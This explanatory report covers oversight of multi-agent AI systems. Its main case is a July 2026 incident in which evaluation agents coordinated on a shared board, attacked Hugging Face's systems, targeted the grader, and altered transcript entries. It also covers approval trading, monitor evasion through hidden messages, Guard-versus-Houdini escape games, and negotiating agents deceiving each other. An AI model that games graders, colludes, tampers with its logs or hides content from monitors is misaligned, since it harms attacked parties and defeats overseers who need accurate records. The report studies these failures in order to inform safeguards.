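Hugging Face's security team first saw the attack as a large number of simultaneous attempts, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*, a Finnish report of a talk by the company's co-founder Thomas Wolf. Some attempts looked clumsy, but there were so many in parallel that the team soon ruled out an ordinary human attacker. When the team tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safety restrictions blocked the work, and the company had to switch to an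 open model that it could adapt and run itself.

By then the attack had largely stopped. At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process ended them, but they don't know what it was. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Wolf said nobody had stolen critical data. But the agents had reached private code repositories and several private database records, and shared them on the board.

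### How far to trust the investigation

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and worked with about 1,300 transcripts. Many were longer than two million tokens, a length that would take a person roughly 100 hours to read. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which often directed subagents. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators could check properly.

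GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models involved in the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on Sol, and about 95% ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI calls "highly persistent". Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, so its summaries may be too charitable or make the group look more impressive than it was. They saw no sign that Sol lied to them, but could not rule this out. The transcripts are also not fully reliable, because agents had altered entries in about 7% of them. The alterations that the investigators found were small, obvious tests.

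The coordinator's name began with "PHASEONE", and Wijk and colleagues at first took this for the name of a stage in one of the group's projects. They learned that it belonged to an agent only on their third visit. If they had stopped after two, they might have published an account that left out the most important coordinator.

The counts of agents and messages are fairly reliable. The investigators traced a random sample of 100 messages back to the transcripts and concluded that, by this measure, they had captured well over 95% of the relevant activity. Claims about motives are less reliable because they depend on a model's interpretation of what other models wrote.

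The investigation's independence is also open to criticism. OpenAI chose the dates and agreed the questions, and it could remove any information that was not already public. It allowed the investigators to publish only 30 passages of the agents' original reasoning and had them paraphrase the rest. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. Wijk and colleagues stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that they did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected their decisions in drafting and redaction.

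The account of the agents' behaviour is embarrassing for OpenAI, so these conditions probably did little to soften it. They matter more for the investigation's scope, which excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards were adequate, whether similar incidents had happened elsewhere in the company, and how training had produced the behaviour. At OpenAI's request, the seven agreed questions included whether the test itself had contributed to the behaviour, so the investigation could much more easily find fault with the test than with the training.

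### Why the agents cooperated

The impossible tasks are only part of the explanation. They gave agents a reason to search widely, and the agent that founded the board asked for help because it was stuck. But if OpenAI launched 20,000 agents and 30% had impossible tasks, about 6,000 agents were stuck, five times as many as used the board. The true figures may differ, because the 30% refers to programs and OpenAI may have assigned more agents to some programs than others. Being stuck also doesn't explain why an agent would risk its own run to help strangers.

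The pursuit of a passing score better explains the direction of the work. Nearly all of the group's large projects targeted the grader, as did 97 of the 100 agents in the sample. The sacrifices also partly fit this explanation. Many volunteers believed they had already spoiled their own chances of passing, so they had little to lose. One agent with a very large remaining budget reasoned this way before it agreed to end its run early. But an agent that cared only about its own score and had no chance of passing would have no reason to help others, and Wijk and colleagues found little sign of agents using the group's discoveries without contributing.

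Training to collaborate could fill that gap. One researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to work with other agents in certain cases, which matches the account Noam Brown later gave of OpenAI's methods. An agent trained this way might treat a request on the board as if it came from a teammate. *When Models Identify as a Swarm*, an online essay, also proposes a feedback loop in which agents that see themselves as part of a group write messages that invite others to do the same, and each new reader becomes more likely to follow as these messages fill the board. This would help explain why late arrivals joined so fast, but nobody has tested it on the models involved.

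*The agents, they just want to talk* (snats) offers a little evidence from an informal replication. A programmer ran five copies of GPT-5.6 in one shared folder and gave them only the task of surviving as long as possible on a limited supply of tokens. They quickly recognised that they shared the space, even without an impossible hacking task. But they had been invited to leave questions and useful updates in the folder, so the result is weak evidence of what agents do when their developers want them kept apart. The agents also overused the common supply of tokens, which suggests that the generosity of the July group doesn't appear in every setting.

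The most plausible account combines the three. Impossible tasks started the search, the score gave hundreds of agents the same goal, and training had made them ready to cooperate, so they acted quickly on one another's messages. OpenAI could test the last part, which is the least certain, by giving the same tasks to a model that had never trained alongside other agents and, separately, by removing the impossible tasks for the original model. OpenAI redacted part of what the investigators had written about the research model's training, so outsiders can't settle the question from the published record.

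Contraptions' *walter mitty effects in ai incident* describes a dispute over what kind of event this was. Some people see the beginnings of a machine civilisation, while sceptics see an ordinary security failure with poor isolation, exposed credentials and excessive privileges. The sceptics are right about how the agents got in, and better isolation would probably have prevented the incident, whatever the agents' habits. Those failures made cooperation possible, but they don't explain why over 90% of the active agents joined an attack that many of them recognised as out of bounds. The talk of civilisation is also overstated, because signatures, mailboxes and file owners are familiar from human software projects, which appear in the models' training data, and the group lasted less than a week.

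*Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, from collusion.wiki, describes about 18,000 posts by what was probably a separate group of agents on DseWiki, a small German volunteer wiki. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's and shared answers to web-research tasks.

### Groups that had permission to cooperate

In a November 2026 experiment, Hugging Face had agents build a chatbot together. The agents exchanged about 175,000 messages and merged more than 8,500 changes into the shared code. Checking went wrong because agents traded approvals, accepting another agent's change in return for acceptance of their own.

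Such a trade doesn't break the formal rule. If every change needs one other agent's approval, two agents can comply every time by approving each other's work without reading it. The project's records would then show thousands of approved changes, and readers couldn't tell from that count how many had been examined.

A research project that ran from 19 August to 12 November 2026 had stricter checks. According to iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), nearly 1,000 agents from 35 laboratories produced 936 studies on alphaXiv, a platform for research papers not yet peer reviewed. People set the general directions and budgets and supplied the computing power. The agents chose their own hypotheses, designed experiments and criticised one another's plans in 229 chats. They also withdrew claims that turned out to be wrong.

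One laboratory set up a journal in which agents served as authors, editors and reviewers. The reviewers read the code as well as the text and reran the experiments on the original data, which exposed errors that couldn't be seen in the manuscript. This makes it harder for agents to hide that they are trading approvals, because anyone can rerun an experiment later and see that a reviewer accepted a result that doesn't hold up.

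The project compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar recent papers by people. Two AI judges scored the papers out of ten without being told which ones the agents had written.

| Criterion | Agents' papers | People's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Rigour of the experiments | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Importance of the results | 7.04 | 7.34 |

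AI judges may favour the way AI systems write, which would inflate the first two leads. That bias would also make the lower scores for novelty and importance more convincing, since the agents trailed despite it. The agents often chose familiar topics or small variations on existing tests, and people still had to search the results for the ones that mattered.

The two groups of about a thousand agents also communicated at very different rates. The researchers' agents sent almost 9,500 messages in twelve weeks, fewer than ten each. The July group sent about 58 messages and files per agent in five days. This may be partly because the researchers' agents already had a direction, a budget and a place to publish, while the July agents had to work all of this out among themselves.

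### A contact list that did not exist

Agents can also waste a lot of effort without breaking any rules. In the AI Village, the public experiment with agents from several companies, the agents once spent days looking for a contact list that one of them had made up.

A single agent can also invent a document, but the invention can be harder to detect in a group. Suppose that in the battery study one searcher mentions a list of German installers that doesn't exist. The analyst puts "get the installer list" in its plan, and a second searcher reports that it hasn't found the list yet. A fourth agent may take these three references for independent evidence, although they all come from the same mistake. Each failed search can look like a reason to search elsewhere. The remedy is to ask the first searcher where it saw the list.

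The July agents made a similar error about the grader. Their belief at least had a source, the paper about the test, but that paper did not describe what OpenAI was running. In both cases the agents worked hard on a shared assumption and could have saved themselves the effort by checking it early.

### What carries over to ordinary deployments

Few companies run anything like the July evaluation. It combined thousands of simultaneous agents, budgets that lasted for days, an unusually persistent model that OpenAI never intended as a product, and tasks that rewarded breaking into software. OpenAI had also switched off the filters that normally limit hacking. A company with ten search agents and an analyst agent will probably face more ordinary problems. James Zou, a computer scientist at Stanford University, said in Science News' *Welcome to the weird world of AI agent teams* that in many settings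 current agents "do not actually work very well as a team".

These cases also don't show how often such behaviour occurs. People studied them because something remarkable happened or because the organisers had planned to publish. For every group that formed a message board, there may be thousands of sets of agents that shared a system and ignored one another. Even in July, most of the agents OpenAI launched don't appear among the 1,200 on the board, and the investigation did not study the rest.

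The cases show that some problems are possible, and a company can act on them with little effort. Agents that run separately but share a storage system can become a group, so the company should check what each agent can read and write there, even if it never planned a team. Ordinary work also includes impossible tasks. If nobody has published battery sales for one of the ten countries, the searcher assigned to that country can't succeed as instructed. If the company accepts "no reliable figure exists" as a complete answer, the searcher has one less reason to look for another way to finish.

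A reporting channel is also worth adding, because some of the July agents wrote that they had nobody to tell. Agents might not use it, though. Other July agents considered reporting and decided that it was not their job, so the instructions would have to say that it is. The company would also have to test whether agents still report a problem when others on the board are telling them to carry on.

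## Why does human oversight weaken as the number of agents grows, and what slows the loss?

A reporting channel helps only if somebody has time to read the reports. One person can probably keep up with the battery team, but a company with 200 agents may produce more reports, requests and results than its staff can read. Oversight weakens as the number of agents grows because they take more actions than people can check, they affect one another in more ways, their reasoning becomes harder to follow, and the AI reviewers that companies add tend to make the same mistakes as the agents.

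### More actions than people can check

The share of actions that people review is

share reviewed = (reviewers × checks per reviewer per hour) / (agents × actions per agent per hour)

Suppose each of the 200 agents takes 30 consequential actions an hour, such as sending an email or changing a record. Five reviewers each check 40 actions an hour, at 90 seconds each. Together they check 200 of the 6,000 actions, or one in 30. If they pick actions at random, they have about a 3% chance of seeing a mistake that happens once. If the same fault recurs in 20 actions, the chance that they see it is 1 − (29/30)²⁰, or about 49%. Checking everything would take 150 reviewers, three for every four agents, and would cancel much of the saving from using agents.

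Reviewers can also see a fault and approve it. In a randomised experiment reported in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who answered permission prompts case by case approved 96 of 238 actions that went beyond the agent's task, or 40%. The table compares the five reviewers' results if they notice every fault in the work they review and if they notice only 60%.

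| Agents | Actions an hour | Share reviewed | Chance of catching a fault that recurs 20 times | Same chance if reviewers notice 60% of faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 600 | 1 in 3 | over 99% | 99% |
| 50 | 1,500 | 2 in 15 | 94% | 81% |
| 200 | 6,000 | 1 in 30 | 49% | 33% |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 1 in 150 | 13% | 8% |

Inattention hardly matters with 20 agents, because the reviewers get several chances to notice the fault, but with 200 it reduces their already modest probability of noticing it by a third. The last column is only an illustration, because the 40% comes from seven actions in an experiment.

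Attention also tends to fall as requests pile up, which security researchers call approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 93% of permission prompts. That figure alone doesn't prove carelessness, because careful users would also accept 93% if that many requests were harmless. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) provides stronger evidence, with software practitioners describing how they became less careful over time, clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when they were in a hurry. A tool that learns from past approvals which actions to let through could therefore start allowing actions that users had approved only out of fatigue.

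Some users stop reviewing agents' actions altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents harming people's files, and problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports had both problems). For example, a prompt to run a set-up script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. Because the collection includes only cases that went wrong, it can't show how risky automatic approval is in general.

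Anthropic's data on experienced users are more encouraging. According to The Decoder, new users of Claude Code approve everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, and the share rises steadily with experience. Anthropic attributes this to growing trust, but notes in *measuring ai agent autonomy in practice* (The Greek Courier, 2026) that the product asks for manual approval by default, so some of the rise may just be users changing the settings to suit themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. They seem to watch and step in instead of approving every step. This can work well for someone running one agent, but nobody can watch 200 at once.

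Automation bias adds to the problem because people trust automated results too readily and stop forming their own view of the task. Reid and colleagues warn that reviewers may eventually lose the skills they need to judge the work, and that the loss can go on for a long time before any visible failure.

Many organisations are not set up for continuous checking. *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations* (Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner, 2025) draws on interviews with six German officials from six agencies. Their data protection and security units usually became involved when an event such as a new project or feature required it, and rarely returned after approving something. An orchestrator that adds subagents as it works could trigger such a review many times a day. Schmitz and colleagues recommend giving more oversight to the departments that use the agents, but the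 officials described staff there as overworked and short of digital skills. Six people recruited through a course on AI can't represent the public sector, though their account of approval procedures will be familiar to many people who have worked in large organisations.

### Making better use of the reviewers

The simplest remedy is to limit each reviewer's workload. Reid and colleagues recommend tracking how long requests wait, how long reviewers spend on each one and how often they overrule an agent. If the load passes the limit, the company has to slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) illustrates the reason for a limit by comparing two safeguards in a model of reviewer fatigue. One requires a person's approval five times, and the other requires it hundreds of times. A malicious action late in the longer series gets through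 because the reviewer is tired, so the safeguard with more approvals protects less. The model doesn't establish whether a particular company's limit should be 40 checks an hour or 10.

Triage by risk directs the available checks to the actions that could do the most harm. An automatic policy handles minor, easily reversed actions, while people review those that are irreversible, unusual or visible outside the company. If 300 of the 6,000 hourly actions are sorted as high-risk, the five reviewers could check 160 of them and use their other 40 checks on a random sample of the 5,700 sorted as low-risk. Reviewers need that sample to find high-risk actions that were sorted wrongly.

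Sorting agents' actions with rules written in advance is difficult. In the permission experiment, some participants wrote rules about what the agent could do, while others decided case by case. Among the first 94 participants, the rule writers' rate of blocking overreach was 25 percentage points lower. A company should therefore test its rules on past actions before relying on them, and shouldn't expect every employee to write good ones. The software practitioners also described agents that did more than anyone had asked while staying within their permissions, which a rule about permitted actions can't catch.

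People can also review a plan before the work begins, which the Singapore Consensus lists as one of several alternatives to approving single actions. Reading one plan for the battery study takes less time than answering 300 prompts. But if the orchestrator changes the plan halfway through, it has to ask for approval again, because the first approval no longer covers what the team is doing.

None of these measures shows whether the reviewers are paying attention. A company can test this by planting errors in the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 35 of 50, their detection rate is about 70%, although with a sample that small the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 81%. Reid and colleagues suggest also giving reviewers plenty of time to judge real past cases, then comparing the results with what reviewers catch under a normal workload. The difference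 shows how much time pressure reduces detection. Planted errors can test only for faults that somebody has thought of, and reviewers who learn to recognise the planted ones will score too well.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) adds that reviewers should stay capable by regularly doing the underlying task without AI help, moving between tasks, and tracking how their acceptance rate changes as they tire. The paper also recommends that nobody review work they benefit from, so a sales manager whose bonus depends on the battery launch shouldn't approve the market estimate. The same principle applies to AI reviewers, since agents traded approvals in Hugging Face's chatbot experiment. These measures take staff time away from reviewing, so a company under pressure will be tempted to drop them first.

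### Safe agents in unsafe combinations

Even if people could check every action, they might approve actions that are each sensible but cause trouble together. A group of n agents has n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs, so growing from 10 agents to 200 raises the number of pairs from 45 to 19,900, more than four hundredfold. Most of these pairs will never exchange anything, but it may be hard to tell in advance which ones matter.

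Two agents that are harmless alone can do damage together. Suppose a forecasting agent estimates next week's demand for batteries from the latest orders, and a purchasing agent orders 10% more than the forecast as a safety margin. Someone tests the forecasting agent with steady orders, and it predicts steady demand. Someone else gives the purchasing agent an accurate forecast of 1,000 batteries, and it orders 1,100, as intended. When the company connects them, the forecasting agent treats the order for 1,100 batteries as demand, and the purchasing agent adds another 10%. After ten weeks of this, the company is ordering about 2,600 batteries a week, even though it has no more customers than before.

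Neither test could have found this fault, because each used fixed inputs. The fault arises only when one agent's output changes the other's input, and it takes several rounds to become visible. A person who approved the orders one by one might also miss it, since each order was only slightly larger than the last.

A system-level test runs the agents together, arranged as they will be in use, with realistic tools and enough rounds for such effects to appear. Reid and colleagues recommend starting in an isolated environment with a few agents and a narrow range of actions, then adding more as the results justify it. They also recommend introducing faults on purpose. Testers could make one searcher stop responding, corrupt a file passed between two agents or have two tools return contradictory figures. They can then see whether the team contains the fault, recovers from it or makes it worse.

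Such tests take many runs because the same starting point can lead to different results. To be 95% confident that a team fails in fewer than 1% of runs, testers need about 300 runs without a failure. Each run involves every agent, and a change to the team weakens the evidence from earlier runs. Reid and colleagues name two further difficulties. Testers have to decide where the system ends, which is hard when agents share files with other departments, and the agents adapt to one another as they work. The researchers conclude that a wide gap remains between what tests cover and what happens in use.

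The company can reduce the amount of testing needed by limiting which agents interact. If each of the 200 agents may exchange messages and files with only five others, there are 500 links to test instead of 19,900 possible ones. Capping the number of agents reduces both the links to test and the actions to review. If the company wants its five reviewers to see at least one action in ten, it can run at most 66 agents at the same pace, and 66 agents form only 2,145 pairs. However, the company loses the work that the other 134 would have done. A cap on agents also doesn't limit how fast each one acts, so a company that mainly wants to avoid overloading its reviewers should cap the total number of actions.

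### Rules for whole sequences of actions

A reviewer who sees only the latest step may be unable to judge it, because the relevant information may lie outside that step. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) describes this as a new problem for approval systems. For example, sending an email is normal, but sending one to an outsider just after reading a confidential file could be a leak.

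Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, propose rules that take the earlier steps into account. They write each rule j as a function

πⱼ(A, P, s*, Σ) → a number from 0 to 1

where A is the agent, P is the path of steps it has taken so far, s* is the action it proposes, and Σ is a shared record of relevant events across all the company's agents. The result is the probability that the action would break the rule. Ordinary permissions are a special case that uses only the agent and the type of action, so they give the same answer whatever came before.

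One of their rules concerns leaks. Each data source has a sensitivity rating, say from 0 to 10. If the searcher has read a file rated 8 and tries to email someone outside the company, the rule returns 8/10, or 0.8. If the most sensitive thing it has read is a price list rated 1, the same email scores 0.1.

The shared record, Σ, is also needed to enforce the rule that a bank must keep its advisers, who know about pending deals, apart from its traders. If the advisory agent has read about a deal and then gives the trading agent a task, the exchange may breach that separation even though each agent has stayed within its own permissions. The rule can stop the exchange because Σ records what the advisory agent has read.

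The software combines all the rules into one score, v = 1 − (1 − π₁)(1 − π₂)…, which is the probability of breaking at least one of them if the rules are independent. Depending on the score, it lets the action proceed, pauses it so that a person can decide, or blocks it and ends the task. Because the software asks for human approval only when the steps so far justify it, reviewers save time, and the software can show them which earlier steps made the action suspicious.

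Like a cap on subagents, these rules need enforcement from outside the agent, because a model may not follow its prompt and a malicious web page can override the prompt. Kaptein and colleagues therefore distinguish voluntary compliance, in which the agent checks with the rule software but could skip the check, from enforced compliance, in which every action must pass through that software before it reaches a tool. If an outside service gives the company only logs, the company can apply the rules only after the agents have acted, so it can detect violations but not prevent them. For safety, the agents should also stop if the rule software fails, so a fault in that one program can halt all 200.

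This is a conceptual proposal without experiments, and Kaptein and Khan work for Kyvvu, a company that is developing this kind of software. Kyvvu's scores are still ratings of how serious a violation would be. To turn them into probabilities, someone would have to label many recorded paths as violations or not, and not enough of those records exist yet. The combined score also rises with each new rule. If five rules each return 0.1, the combined score is 0.41, which might block an action to which no single rule gives a high score. Kaptein and colleagues suggest running new rules for a while without enforcing them, to see what they would have blocked.

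Agents that can write code are harder to oversee, because a script may read, combine and send data while the rule software records only one step, "run script". The software can record more if the script runs in an environment that reports each operation separately, but connecting the two is an unsolved engineering problem. An agent could also learn to choose steps that each score low but together reach a forbidden result. Kaptein and colleagues consider this unlikely in current agents, but *Let the Agent Do It?* notes that agents are already designed to look for another route after a refusal.

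Delegation can also hide the use of sensitive files. If a subagent reads a file with a sensitivity rating of 8 and returns a short summary, the orchestrator's own path contains no sensitive file, so its next email looks harmless. Kaptein and colleagues propose returning at least the highest sensitivity rating with the summary. They do not settle how much of a subagent's violation should count against the agent that launched it.

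### Records that nobody can follow

To judge a team's whole sequence of actions, reviewers have to reconstruct it from the separate records of several agents. For example, the searcher may have misread a table, the analyst may have assumed that the figure covered the whole country, and the orchestrator may have kept it because two agents seemed to agree. Each record can be clear on its own, but reviewers have to read them together to explain the error. That can also take a long time. At the reading speed that the investigators of the July 2026 attack assumed, one person would need 50 hours to read the output of ten searchers that each produced 100,000 tokens.

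Agents' messages may also become harder for people to read. Agents now reason and communicate in ordinary words because their models learned from human writing, which Reid and colleagues call somewhat fortuitous. If developers train models only to finish tasks quickly, the models may move towards shorthand that works well between agents but means little to people. A model that loses reward whenever a monitor objects to its messages may also learn to word them to avoid objections, or even to hide their content in text that looks innocent.

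Reid and colleagues advise developers to keep the monitor's scores out of the training signal. A company that buys its models can't make developers do this. A developer that protects readability may also end up with models that perform somewhat worse than those of a competitor that doesn't.

The reasoning a model writes while it works can be readable but differ from what determines its action. Reid and colleagues still regard these records as one of the best available tools, partly because a model can't solve some tasks without writing down certain steps.

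Within a single company, a few measures help. The company can attach a standard summary to each handoff, recording who passed what to whom and why, so that a reviewer can follow the work without reading every message. A map of the links between agents shows where a wrong figure could have spread. Software can search, group and summarise the records, but if a model writes the summaries, it may miss what the agents missed. The company can also have another model paraphrase messages before delivery, which would break many hidden codes but not all.

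Companies can test whether these measures work. Reid and colleagues suggest asking reviewers to explain what happened in a sample of finished tasks, what evidence the agents used and where someone could have intervened. The company records how accurate the explanations are and how long they took. If a reviewer needs an afternoon to explain a task that the agents finished in ten minutes, the records may be good enough for an investigation, but they won't help anyone intervene in time.

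### AI reviewers that share the agents' mistakes

AI reviewers don't get tired and could check all 6,000 actions an hour. Anthropic has built one for Claude Code that replaces most permission prompts. Actions that only read data and edits to files within the project skip review because they are harmless or easy to reverse. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 examines the rest. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders what the first flags. The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action.

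The classifier also checks handoffs. A subagent treats its orchestrator's instructions as if they came from the user, so every task looks authorised to it. Anthropic therefore compares the task with the user's actual request before the subagent starts. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reads the record of its actions and warns the orchestrator if something looks wrong.

In tests on 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's employees, the full system wrongly blocked 0.4%. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. The cases also came from sessions in which somebody had noticed the problem, so subtler ones are probably missing. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For instance,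 a request to tidy up a proposed code change doesn't give permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic accepts that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

The classifier could still be a large improvement for the company with 200 agents. If six of the 6,000 hourly actions were dangerous and the error rates held, it would block five of them and miss one, and it would also block about 24 harmless actions. Five reviewers could easily look at those 29 blocked actions each hour.

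A second AI reviewer might catch that one, but only if it makes different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions and found that when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. In a second collection of 349 models, with more options per question, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

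Suppose an analyst agent gives 100 wrong answers, and a checker would itself get 50 of those questions wrong. When both are wrong, they give the same answer 60% of the time. If the checker approves whatever matches its own answer, it approves 30 of the 100 errors, compared with 17 if the agreement were random. A second such checker, if its mistakes were independent of the first's, would approve 9 of those 30. But those 30 questions have the most tempting wrong answers, so a real second checker will probably approve more.

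Using a checker from another company reduces shared mistakes only slightly. On the first set of questions, models from the same company shared wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs. The difference was larger for accuracy: when one model's accuracy was one standard deviation higher (a typical difference between models), agreement on wrong answers was about 5 points higher. Strong models may therefore tend to make the same mistakes even when they come from different companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues also found that models acting as judges overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company.

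*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of questions, but the majority didn't always choose that answer. Reviewing an agent's actions differs from taking a multiple-choice exam because the reviewer may have to understand a user's wishes as well as the facts. Still, the exam results show that agreement among AI reviewers is much weaker evidence than the number of reviewers suggests.

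AI reviewers may also be weaker than the agents they check, since checking every action with the best model would be expensive. In Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, this gap is the central variable. They had language models play four games in which a "Guard" tries to oversee a "Houdini" that tries to defeat the oversight. They measured skill in Elo points, a scale from chess on which the chance that the Guard wins is

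p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

where E_G and E_H are the two players' ratings in that game. A player who is 400 points ahead wins ten games out of eleven. Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with each model's general ability, for which they used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare models' answers. The last column of the table gives the estimated chance of successful oversight when the Houdini is 400 points ahead in general ability.

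| Game | What the Guard has to do | What happened with more capable models | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers must find the one hidden enemy among the players | Both sides improved, the Guards faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge must decide which of two debaters is right, without the source text | The judge improved, the debaters didn't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | An inspector must spot a flaw hidden in a working program | Both sides improved, the Houdini faster | 10.0% |
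| Wargames | A monitor must stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | The Guard improved, the Houdini hardly did | 9.4% |

Debate looks much better than the others, but a judge who tossed a coin would be right half the time.

These estimates already allow for nested oversight, in which a trusted weak model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks a stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. If the overseer's easier task gives it a 400-point advantage over an opponent of equal general ability, one step across a 400-point gap succeeds 50% of the time. Two 200-point steps succeed 76% of the time each, or 58% together. Four 100-point steps succeed 85% of the time each, but only 52% together. Intermediate reviewers can therefore help up to a point, but without the overseer's advantage they make the result worse.

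The percentages shouldn't be applied directly to a company's agents. The models came from 2025 or earlier and played roles assigned by prompts. The nested estimates assume that the steps are independent, and most agents that make a mistake in a market study aren't trying to hide it. The comparison between games is more useful because it shows that a weak reviewer's chances of success depend heavily on the task. A small model may not be able to tell whether a market forecast is sound, but it can open the original web page and check that the figure and currency match.

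Such a check also reduces shared error, because the answer comes from the page rather than from what the two models have in common. It works only where a reliable source exists. For judgements without one, such as whether a user would have wanted an action, people can follow Kim, Garg and colleagues' advice for comparing models, which is to measure each judge's errors against correct answers for each model it judges. People therefore have to supply some of those answers.

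People also have to check actions that the AI reviewer approved, because any dangerous actions it missed will be among them. After checking the 29 blocked actions, the five reviewers can check 171 of the almost 6,000 approved actions each hour. If one dangerous action gets through every hour, they have a 3% chance of seeing it within the hour and a 69% chance of seeing at least one in a 40-hour week. On average, they would find the first after about 35 hours, by which time about 34 others would have gone through.

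## What goes wrong when agent teams built by different organisations interact?

Human reviewers, AI classifiers and rule software all rely on a company being able to read its own agents' logs, change their instructions and cancel their work. Suppose the searcher in the battery study buys sales data from a supplier's sales agent. Neither company can see the prompt, model or logs of the other's agent. Both want a sale, but the buyer wants a low price and the supplier wants a high one. Once the agents have agreed, neither company can cancel the deal alone.

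Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, divide the failures that can follow into miscoordination, conflict and collusion.

| Failure | The agents' goals | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | The same, or nearly | The agents fail to work together | The searcher and the sales agent count batteries differently |
| Conflict | Different but overlapping | The agents miss an outcome that would make one side better off and neither worse off | Both agents bluff, and a sale that would have suited both companies falls through |
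| Collusion | Any, in a setting where people want the agents to compete | The agents cooperate at someone else's expense | Two suppliers' sales agents keep their prices high |

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as agents get better at communicating and at predicting one another. Conflict and collusion may get worse, because more capable agents can be better at pursuing goals that harm others. These three categories cover agents that pursue their goals competently. Hammond and colleagues treat an agent's vulnerabilities, such as a tendency to obey malicious messages, as a separate source of risk.

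### The same word with two meanings

Structured handoffs, which make an agent fill in every required field of a form, can't guarantee that both sides read a field the same way. Reid and colleagues note that "deadline" or "authorised" may mean different things in two organisations. Suppose the supplier's data has a field called "units sold". The supplier counts battery modules, while the company's analyst agent counts complete home systems, which have three modules on average. The supplier enters 300,000 for 100,000 systems, so the battery study overstates sales threefold. The form is complete and the number is plausible, so neither agent has a reason to ask. If one company ran both agents, an engineer could find the mismatch by comparing their prompts, but here each company can see only its own agent's prompt. Reid and colleagues don't measure how often such mismatches occur.

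Agents trained on different conventions can fail when they have to work together. In a driving experiment, Hammond and colleagues trained one copy of GPT-3.5 to move right for an emergency vehicle, as in the United States, and another to move left, as in India. When the two had to clear a path together, they failed in 31 of 40 simulations, even though each correctly followed its own country's rule. Copies without this training failed in only 2. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, but more capable models would have the same problem if they could not agree on a side first.

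Agents with a common goal can usually solve such problems by talking. One announces what it will do and the other goes along, since neither gains by lying. But they first have to notice the problem, and nothing about the word "units" shows them that they interpret it differently. Reid and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations agree on the meaning of important terms in advance and test their agents together.

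### Bargaining with another company's agent

When the two sides want different things, an agent may have a reason to mislead. Even if the supplier has promised to deal honestly, its sales agent decides during the negotiation how to follow that promise, and may decide badly. Reid and colleagues describe several tactics that could result. The sales agent might invent a rival buyer, or deliver ten small orders honestly and then take a large payment for data it doesn't have. It might also find a weakness in the searcher's strategy. If the searcher always offers $2,000 and then agrees to split the difference, the sales agent gets $3,000 by asking for $4,000, and $4,000 by asking for $6,000.

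Even honest agents can miss a good deal because each knows something the other doesn't. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 paper, tests this with a buyer that knows the demand for its product and a seller that doesn't. They bargain over a quantity and a total payment. In its tests, the strongest models reached 98.9% efficiency and the baseline models 91.0%. Efficiency here measures the joint gain, not how the two sides shared it. The strongest models also took slightly longer, averaging 3.25 rounds compared with 2.75, apparently because they tried more proposals before settling.

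Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) shows who gains when one side has a better model. For a week in December 2025, 69 of the company's employees let Claude agents buy and sell their belongings, with $100 each to spend. The agents interviewed their owners about what they wanted, then negotiated without checking back. In the market whose deals the employees honoured by exchanging the goods, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

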